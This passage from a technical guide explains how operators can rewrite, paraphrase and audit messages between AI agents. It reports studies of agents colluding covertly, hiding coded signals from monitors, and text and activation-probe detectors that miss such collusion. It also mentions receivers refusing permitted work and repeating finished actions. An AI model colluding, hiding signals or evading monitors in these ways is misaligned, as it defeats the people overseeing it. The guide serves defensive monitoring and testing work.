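A gap does not prove that the agents are hiding anything. An executor that remembers Tuesday may understand "the same fix as Tuesday" when a trusted reader cannot. The slang in Baronchelli's experiments could produce a gap for the same reason. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several readers, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. In a team of agents, it would also make sense to give the reader the receiver's files and history.

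The gap can also be too small when the open content of a message helps a weak reader more than it helps the receiver, because the reader started with less information. When Anwar and colleagues used a reader with 3 billion parameters, the gap was negative for texts with only a little encoding.

The size of the gap also depends on the test questions. In one experiment, a simple cipher scrambled the words in a text but left the numbers alone. The gap was close to zero for questions about the answers to mathematics problems, but much larger for questions about whether the text mentioned being evaluated. An operator who tests only whether a reader can tell which migration script will run might miss a signal about whether to wait for the backup.

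In the experiment with two paraphrasers, the gap revealed all six signals planted in the original loan summaries, and ranged from 27 to 52 points. One of the largest gaps, for summaries with a signal in their headings, was partly a false alarm because their style was unfamiliar to the trusted reader. The reader made the right decision for only 48% of these summaries. When it first rewrote each one in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries, even though the rewriting did not reveal the code.

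To measure the gap, an operator must be able to replay a message to both models in a setting where a wrong decision does no harm. The message must also affect the receiver's answers during the test. If the receiver would use the information only weeks later, the measured gap may be zero.

### A paraphraser that informs the reader

A paraphraser can shrink the gap by putting the hidden content into plain language, so that the trusted reader benefits too, or by destroying it, so that the receiver no longer benefits. Both lower the same measurement, but only the first lets the monitor see what the message contained.

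Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use the first method on the coin task by paraphrasing reasoning from the model that used all four code words. Training rewarded the paraphraser for a small normalised gap and penalised it whenever its version changed the receiver's answer, which discouraged it from simply destroying the information. The trusted reader knew none of the code words.

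For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser to support correct answers and leave the receiver's answers unchanged, with no reward for closing the gap. Only the first paraphraser greatly increased what the trusted reader gained from the text, and because the receiver still gained about as much as before, the gap almost disappeared.

This result is promising, but the problem was very easy. The test used four code words with fixed meanings, every question had a known answer, and the text was one model's own reasoning. To train a similar paraphraser for a team of agents, the operator would need test questions about whatever the agents might be hiding, and may not know what that is.

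Giving the trained paraphraser's output to the next agent would also fail to suppress covert coordination, because the receiver would keep the hidden information and may even find it easier to understand. For a team, it might be better to give the monitor the version that explains hidden content and the receiver a version that tries to remove it. The experiment did not test this combination.

Giving the trusted reader more time to reason also reduced the gap on the coin task. The more time it had, the more often it worked out what the code words meant. Operators can try this without training anything, although it makes monitoring slower and more expensive.

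### Collusion detectors that read text

A monitor may be used more to detect whether several agents are secretly working together than to interpret what a message means. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested detectors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a choice in public for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, one or more members had private instructions to covertly steer the group towards the option that the evidence did not support.

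The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts each detector caught before the vote. The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of the other discussions triggered it. The other discussions included those of honest committees and those where agents refused to collude.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier based on each agent's stated positions | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B reading the discussion | 10% |
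| Fine-tuned text classifier (ModernBERT) | 18% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Mistral Small reading the discussion | 25% |
| Best probe of the agents' internals | 86% |

The text detectors did poorly partly because there was often little to read. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up 19% of all successful attempts. Changing the rewriter would not help a text monitor much when the agents reveal so little in public.

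A rule that checked only for votes for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from other discussions almost perfectly, but it couldn't detect anything before the vote. Similarly, a monitor that checks agents' actions can't warn of harm in advance if the first suspicious action is also the harmful one.

Mohsin and Rahman did not paraphrase the discussions, so we can only infer how paraphrasing would affect these detectors. They built the classifier in the first row to estimate the most that anyone could learn from the agents' public positions, yet several detectors that read the actual text caught more. Those detectors must have used something else, such as tone, hedging or particular words. Paraphrasing changes these features, so it could easily remove much of the detectors' advantage.

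Open collusion should be easier to detect after a careful paraphrase than covert collusion. Mohsin and Rahman also used recordings from another experiment, in which agents colluded without instructions and discussed it openly. A word-count classifier scored 0.89 on these recordings, where 1 means that every colluding case ranks above every honest one and 0.5 is chance. A faithful paraphrase would keep an agreement such as "approve mine and I'll approve yours" readable, but a summary might omit it. The word-count classifier would probably need retraining on paraphrased text, while a language model that reads for meaning should lose less accuracy.

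A paraphraser that removes a hidden signal from a message also removes the evidence of it. The agents can no longer coordinate through that signal, but a monitor that reads only the paraphrase doesn't learn that they tried. If the operator also checks the original message, a failed attempt can still lead to an investigation.

### Collusion detectors that read model internals

A monitor can also examine the model while it writes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on committee discussions. It then applied them, without retraining, to blackjack games in which agents secretly shared information about the cards through public signals. The best method for each of four open models scored between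 0.99 and 1.00 on the same scale.

Claude models that read the transcripts could tell colluding games from honest ones only if they had seen examples of that type of signal. When the examples came from the probes' training data instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

Mohsin and Rahman found that a probe could achieve such scores by detecting instructions to collude, since in earlier tests every colluder had those instructions and no honest agent did. They therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A probe trained like those of Rose and colleagues could not tell colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text the model was processing.

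The 86% in the table comes from this better probe, so it mostly shows that a probe can detect an agent with collusive instructions. The probe also raised an alarm in 59% of cases where agents had the instructions but did not act on them. A probe trained to detect the decision to collude, using agents that were free to join or refuse, caught only 45% of attempts.

Detecting the instructions is still useful if an attacker has planted them where the operator can't see them. Even with no instructions in the text, the probes ranked agents trained to collude well above honest ones, scoring 0.995 in one comparison. But at the original alarm threshold, the same probe also flagged 21 to 28% of the honest discussions.

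Probes may do worse when agents start colluding on their own. Rose and colleagues' probes transferred only partly to such cases, including a setting where agents stated their coordination in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, on the recordings of open collusion, so replacing the word-count classifier with it would have made detection worse.

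Mohsin and Rahman's probes use activations recorded as an agent writes its message, before a rewriter would change anything. Paraphrasing the delivered text therefore cannot alter the probes' readings.

Paraphrasing a message can change the receiving agent's activations, because they depend on the text it has read. Changes in the text can also make an alarm threshold unreliable. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee discussions and code reviews, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. An operator who starts paraphrasing messages should probably reset the threshold using honest discussions that have gone through the same paraphraser.

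Probes also require access to each model's internals, which most operators don't have for commercial models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, points out that this problem is worse when agents belong to different organisations. A company can't inspect a supplier's model, so it has to rely on messages, tool calls and timing. Ghanem proposes combining all three with signs that agents' messages predict the outcome across many runs. Tool calls remain visible in the logs after messages are rewritten, but statistics about wording require the original text. A rewriter that releases messages in batches would also obscure their timing, unless the operator records when each original arrived.

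## Setting up and testing a message rewriter

An operator setting up a rewriter starts by listing what it must remove, because the list determines which kind of rewriting is needed. For the team running the database migration, the list might include customers' addresses, instructions copied from web pages, and hidden signals in the choice of words. Software can replace an address with a customer number without rewording anything else. Only the hidden signals are a reason to paraphrase every message. If nothing on the list requires shorter messages, the rewriter shouldn't shorten them, because summarising caused most of the losses of warnings and rules in the experiments.

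Each item on the list needs a few example messages with correct rewrites. Some examples should contain text that looks like a target but should stay in the message. For instance, the rewriter should pass on "Keep this out of the client report", and the monitor should get an alert.

### Fields that skip the rewriter

Warnings, the people responsible for them, audience limits and exact values should reach the receiver without being freely reworded. Asking the rewriter to keep them is not enough. When Wang and colleagues told a summariser to preserve users' instructions, fewer than 40% survived in ordinary chat histories, far below the rate when the instructions were kept in a separate list.

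Exact values have the same problem. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which a summary compressed 2,000 drug facts to about 1/37 of their length. Claude could then answer only 8 of 20 questions and reported the other 12 facts as missing, while a separate store of the facts returned all 20. Few handoffs need such heavy compression, but a program can copy a dosage or an account number with very little computation.

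An agent could hide a signal in a field that skips the rewriter, so the operator has to limit what the sender can enter there. Suppose a warning form offers four stop conditions and lets the reviewer name any of eight people as responsible. That makes 32 combinations, or up to 5 bits per warning. If software looks up the responsible person instead, the reviewer chooses only the stop condition, which can carry up to 2 bits. Even 2 bits could carry a signal, so the monitor should also check whether the warnings are true.

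| Field | What the sender may choose | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop instruction and the condition that lifts it | One entry from a fixed list | The sender, until the responsible person lifts it |
| Responsible person | Nothing | The staff directory or policy record |
| Audience limit | A narrower audience, never a wider one | The list attached to the source |
| Exact value, such as an amount or file name | Which record to cite | The database or code repository |
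| Degree of doubt | One step on a short scale | The sender |

A fixed list of warnings won't cover new kinds, so the form can include an entry such as "other: stop and ask a person", which makes the executor wait while somebody reads the original message.

Software should record who vouched for a field, because anyone can write "approved by the database owner" in a message. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness, the code that runs between model calls, label each piece of text with its source and level of trust. The paper cites a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool's output to the call that produced it prevented this.

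Labels also need a rule for text that combines several sources. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) restricts such text to readers who may see every source. A similar rule for trust would give a summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but then a single untrusted web page would make the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

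### The order of operations

For each message, the system can work in this order:

1. Software stores the original message.
2. It takes out the protected fields and checks them against the trusted records.
3. A sanitiser removes private and harmful content from the remaining text, before any summarising.
4. The rewriter paraphrases the sanitised text or, if necessary, shortens it.
5. Software puts the protected fields back, with warnings above any instruction to act and each doubt beside the claim it qualifies.
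6. A program checks that every field, name and number is unchanged. A model then checks whether the free text contradicts a field, for example by saying "run it tonight" below a stop instruction.
7. If either check fails, a fixed rule holds the message until software repairs it or a person reads it.

Shah and Kathrotia's results support using both exact and model-based checks. They planted faults in 120 of 240 simulated runs, including 20 runs in which a summary lost a user's constraint. Exact checks caught 110 of the faulty runs with no false alarms. All ten misses were reworded constraints, so exact checks missed half of the lost constraints, the faults that matter most here. The full system, which adds model-based checks, missed only two faulty runs. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, so the checks will probably do worse on unexpected faults.

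Exact checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Model-based checks are slower, and text planted in a message could make them give wrong results. A fixed rule, not the checking model, should therefore determine what happens to a message that fails.

### What it costs to store the originals

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps the raw record, the memory derived from it and the exact prompt as separate, linked layers. For a rewriter, these would be the original message, the rewritten message and the text the receiver read. The text the receiver read can differ from the rewritten message if other software cuts it to fit the model's input limit. With all three, an investigator can tell whether the sender, the rewriter or the delivery software left out a warning.

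Storing text takes little disk space. At Shah and Kathrotia's estimate of 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of audit records, plus the texts themselves. Screenshots would need hundreds of megabytes or more.

The archive's larger drawback is the risk to privacy. It gathers in one place all the private details that the rewriter kept from the other agents, so a single theft could expose more than any one agent saw. Shah and Kathrotia recommend encrypting the full texts or restricting access to them. For identifiers, they suggest keyed hashes, codes computed with a secret key. These let software recognize that two records concern the same customer without revealing who it is. But a monitor looking for odd wording still has to read the text.

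A reasonable arrangement is to let the monitoring software read every original, let a person open one only after an alarm, and log each time they do. The agents should have no access. It is harder to decide how long to keep the originals. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any text that has fed into an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists, which could be years. That is hard to justify for a team that schedules medical appointments and can do little damage. Such a team might delete originals after a few weeks and keep only a record of which fields changed. A team that can alter a live database has a better case for keeping originals longer.

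### Letting the receiver ask

A receiver can recover some missing content by asking for it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. To find out what goes wrong in handoffs, they had annotators classify the errors in 824 execution logs. The table shows the share of each error type in those logs and in their later benchmark tests, where the shares were somewhat different.

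| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Share in the logs | Share in the tests | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message lacks a necessary detail | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong or malformed result passes as correct | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | Agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
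| Capability gap | The work goes to an agent without the right skill | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

A question counted as settling an error if AgentAsk didn't need to ask again, so the answer may still have been wrong. A rewriter can drop a detail, garble a number or rename a function, so it can cause all of these errors except capability gaps. Renaming may be the most troublesome, because one question settled referential drift much less often than it settled a data gap.

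Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and code rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, it rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. The paper's abstract credits AgentAsk with a gain of up to 4.69 points, but that is the GPT-5 result. On one mathematics benchmark, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by 4.9%, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5.

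These tests didn't involve a rewriter or any warnings. An executor has no reason to ask about a warning if nothing in the message shows that there was one. The rewriter should therefore leave a visible marker wherever it removes something, such as "customer detail withheld". The component that answers questions needs access to the original message, and it must apply the same audience limits as the rewriter, or agents could get private details by asking. Its answers should also go through the rewriter, since an agent could hide a signal in a question or a reply.

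Some questions need a person to answer them. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time, and the system records the reply. When the question concerns a possible warning, the default should be to wait.

### Checking a summary against later work

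A summary is hard to judge when it is written, because nobody knows yet what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue from its full history while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken a few more steps. Another model call then judges whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts the agent used in those steps. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

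In one example, an agent was looking for a first name and had three candidates left. The summary listed Declan and Brian but dropped Tom, the correct answer, and the agent never considered Tom again. Omissions like this caused about 90% of the failures. They are hard to find by comparing a summary with its source, because every summary omits something.

Slipstream raised success rates by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research. The judge rejected 5.4 to 8.5% of the coding summaries and 1.0 to 3.5% of the web research summaries. When Chen and colleagues kept the parallel process but removed the judge, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary summarising, so the improvement came from the judge's check. Most of the improvement remained when the judge had only two or three billion parameters. Other operators may see smaller gains, because the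 coding agents in these tests summarised their work after only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which gave errors many chances to occur.

Slipstream's check covers only what the agent needs soon. In the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour did so within three steps, but a limit on who may read Friday's report would not come up in the next three steps on Monday. An agent that follows a rule by not emailing anyone also leaves no step for the judge to compare. Slipstream therefore checks working facts well, but warnings and limits still need protected fields.

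Slipstream also relies on the same agent continuing its work, but a sender usually stops after a handoff. During testing, an operator could instead give the original message to a second copy of the receiver in a sandbox and compare its first few steps with those of the receiver that got the rewritten message. This roughly doubles the receiver's work during those steps, so it makes more sense for a sample of messages than for all of them.

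### A test with planted items

The most direct way to test a rewriter is to give it messages whose correct rewrite the operator already knows. The messages should come from the team's own work, with invented names in place of real ones. Most should contain at least one warning, expression of doubt, limit on who may read the message, or exact value. A few should contain none of these, to show whether the rewriter invents restrictions. The operator should also include some open misconduct, such as a proposal to skip the backup check, to test the monitor.

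The position and type of the planted items matter. Wang and colleagues found that most summarisers were more likely to keep an instruction if it came near the end of the history, and that instructions about how to work survived least often. Some of the planted doubts should concern values in structured fields, since Shi and colleagues point out that a field can hide uncertainty about whether its value is correct.

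The operator then runs the executor from the same saved state with the original message, the rewritten message and no message, in both a permitted and a forbidden version of each case, as Zhu did for delivery alone. The results might look like this (all numbers invented):

| Measure | Original | Rewritten | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that still forbid the action | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Doubts at the right strength | 100% | 78% | 0% |
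| Audience limits present | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Exact values correct | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Task success when the action is permitted | 90% | 86% | 55% |
| Violations when the action is forbidden | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Misconduct caught by a monitor that reads the delivered text | 80% | 60% | 35% |

An operator who looked only at task success would see a drop of four points and might be satisfied. But violations have more than doubled. One way to express this is the share of the message's protection that remains after rewriting:

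> protection kept = (V_withheld − V_rewritten) / (V_withheld − V_original) = (18 − 8) / (18 − 3) ≈ 67%

V is the violation rate. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure but compare the result with what happens when they paste the instruction back in after summarising. The formula is useful only if withholding the message raises violations. Otherwise, as in Zhu's tasks where the executor already had a safe option, the operator should compare the raw rates.

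In the invented results, rewriting preserves 95% of the warnings but only 67% of the protection. The executor may be treating softened doubts as permission to proceed, so the operator should read the messages that led to violations. The monitor's 20-point loss is a reason to give it the original messages.

The text and the executor's actions need separate scores, because Sun and colleagues found that a careful executor can act safely on a damaged handoff.

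The number of steps the receiver takes is also worth recording. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had other agents take over. New agents that received only the files took a median of 49 to 175 steps, depending on the model. A summary or structured notes cut this by 20 to 46%, and the full log cut it by 57 to 59%. The share of tasks solved changed much less. If a receiver rereads files and repeats tests after a rewrite, the rewrite probably removed useful information, even if the receiver finishes the task.

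### Survival over several rewrites and the number of trials

A loss rate that looks small for one rewrite can be serious in a chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewrite keeps 95% of warnings and that losses are independent. After four rewrites, the share that remains is:

> 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

About one warning in five is gone. To keep 95% after four rewrites, each would have to keep about 98.7%.

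Some warnings are easier to lose than others, so real losses are not independent. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, about one of the three rules remained after ten summaries. If each summary had independently lost rules at the rate of the first, almost none would have remained. The multiplication is therefore reasonable as a warning but predicts actual losses poorly, so an operator whose messages pass through four rewriters should test all four in sequence.

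A test with no losses can also be misleading. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of seeing no loss in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A rewriter that passes all 300 trials may still lose about 1% of warnings, or two a week for a team that sends 200 a week. When no warnings are lost in testing, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates the highest plausible loss rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a loss. If the rewriter loses three warnings in 300 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

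The trials also have to be different enough to count as independent. Rewriting 30 messages ten times each gives 300 results, but if the outcome depends mostly on the message, they provide little more information than 30 trials would. Even if 30 trials show no losses, the true loss rate could be almost 10%.

### When the receiver ignores a correct record

A receiver can get a message wrong even when the rewriter preserves it perfectly. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six models that took over unfinished work from another agent. In some tasks, the earlier agent had already updated the address on an order, and the only remaining step was a report.

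In 19 of these tasks, the handoff explicitly recorded the completed update and the new address. The six models made 114 attempts using structured notes, and two of the attempts repeated the update. Both were on the same task, one by DeepSeek V3.2 and the other by Qwen 3.5 Plus. Qwen also didn't file the report, but it did when given an excerpt of the most recent messages instead of the notes. None of the 114 attempts with such excerpts repeated the update.

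The problem was therefore rare, and two cases from one task can't show that structured notes caused it. Unlike a repeated address update, a repeated payment does harm. A payment tool that rejects a second identical request is a better safeguard than an improved rewriter, which would not help here because the record had reached the receiver.

Structured notes did better elsewhere. They raised the share of runs that correctly reported the completed action from 77.3% to 87.3%. With GPT-5.4, they scored 92.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 89.7 for recent messages and 87.3 for a prose summary of similar length. The length limit had cut off the ends of some summaries, but structured notes were still about 3 points ahead when Li and colleagues excluded those summaries and compared only tasks where both formats drew on the same information.

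### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the models tested. In the takeover benchmark, structured notes improved the average scores of five receivers, but Kimi K2's score on tasks with tools fell by 9.4 points. KC and Budathoki also found that no format was best for every receiver.

Salle and colleagues saw similar differences between models that summarise their own work. When they removed a model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. Saving the full history to a file the agent could consult made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Opus, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores come from three papers with two runs each, so chance may explain part of the differences. They are still a good reason not to assume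 that a change that seems harmless will work well with a new model.

An operator should therefore repeat the planted test whenever the model or instructions change for the sender, rewriter, receiver or monitor. Keeping one set of messages fixed makes the results comparable over time. A second set should be new each time, because people who adjust a rewriter until it passes the fixed set may barely improve how it handles other messages. If a provider can update a model without notice, the operator should also run the fixed set on a schedule.

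### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The executor acts before a condition is met | The rewriter dropped or softened the stop instruction, or the executor ignored it | Read the exact text delivered, then rerun with the full warning restored |
| Warnings disappear but no violations follow | The executor is careful or already has a safe option | Score the text separately, and try a less cautious executor |
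| The receiver repeats finished work | The record of completion is missing, or the receiver ignored it | Look for the record in the delivered text |
| The receiver rereads files and repeats tests | The rewriter cut reasons or results | Compare the number of steps with the original and the rewritten message |
| The receiver refuses permitted work or asks too often | The rewriter removed a necessary detail or invented a restriction | Trace each restriction to its source |
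| A private fact reaches the wrong reader | The fact survived without its audience limit, or an agent obtained it by asking | Count leaks among messages that contain the fact, and review answered questions |
| The team treats a guess as settled | The rewriter strengthened the claim or separated the doubt from it | Compare the original and rewritten claims side by side |
| The monitor raises fewer alarms | Misconduct fell, or the rewriter removed the evidence | Plant misconduct and give the monitor the originals |
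| Work gets worse after paraphrasing begins | The paraphraser lost details, its style distracts the receiver, or it disrupted a hidden code | Check the facts, then change only the format |
| Results shift although the operator changed nothing | A provider updated a model, or the team's work changed | Rerun the fixed set of planted messages |
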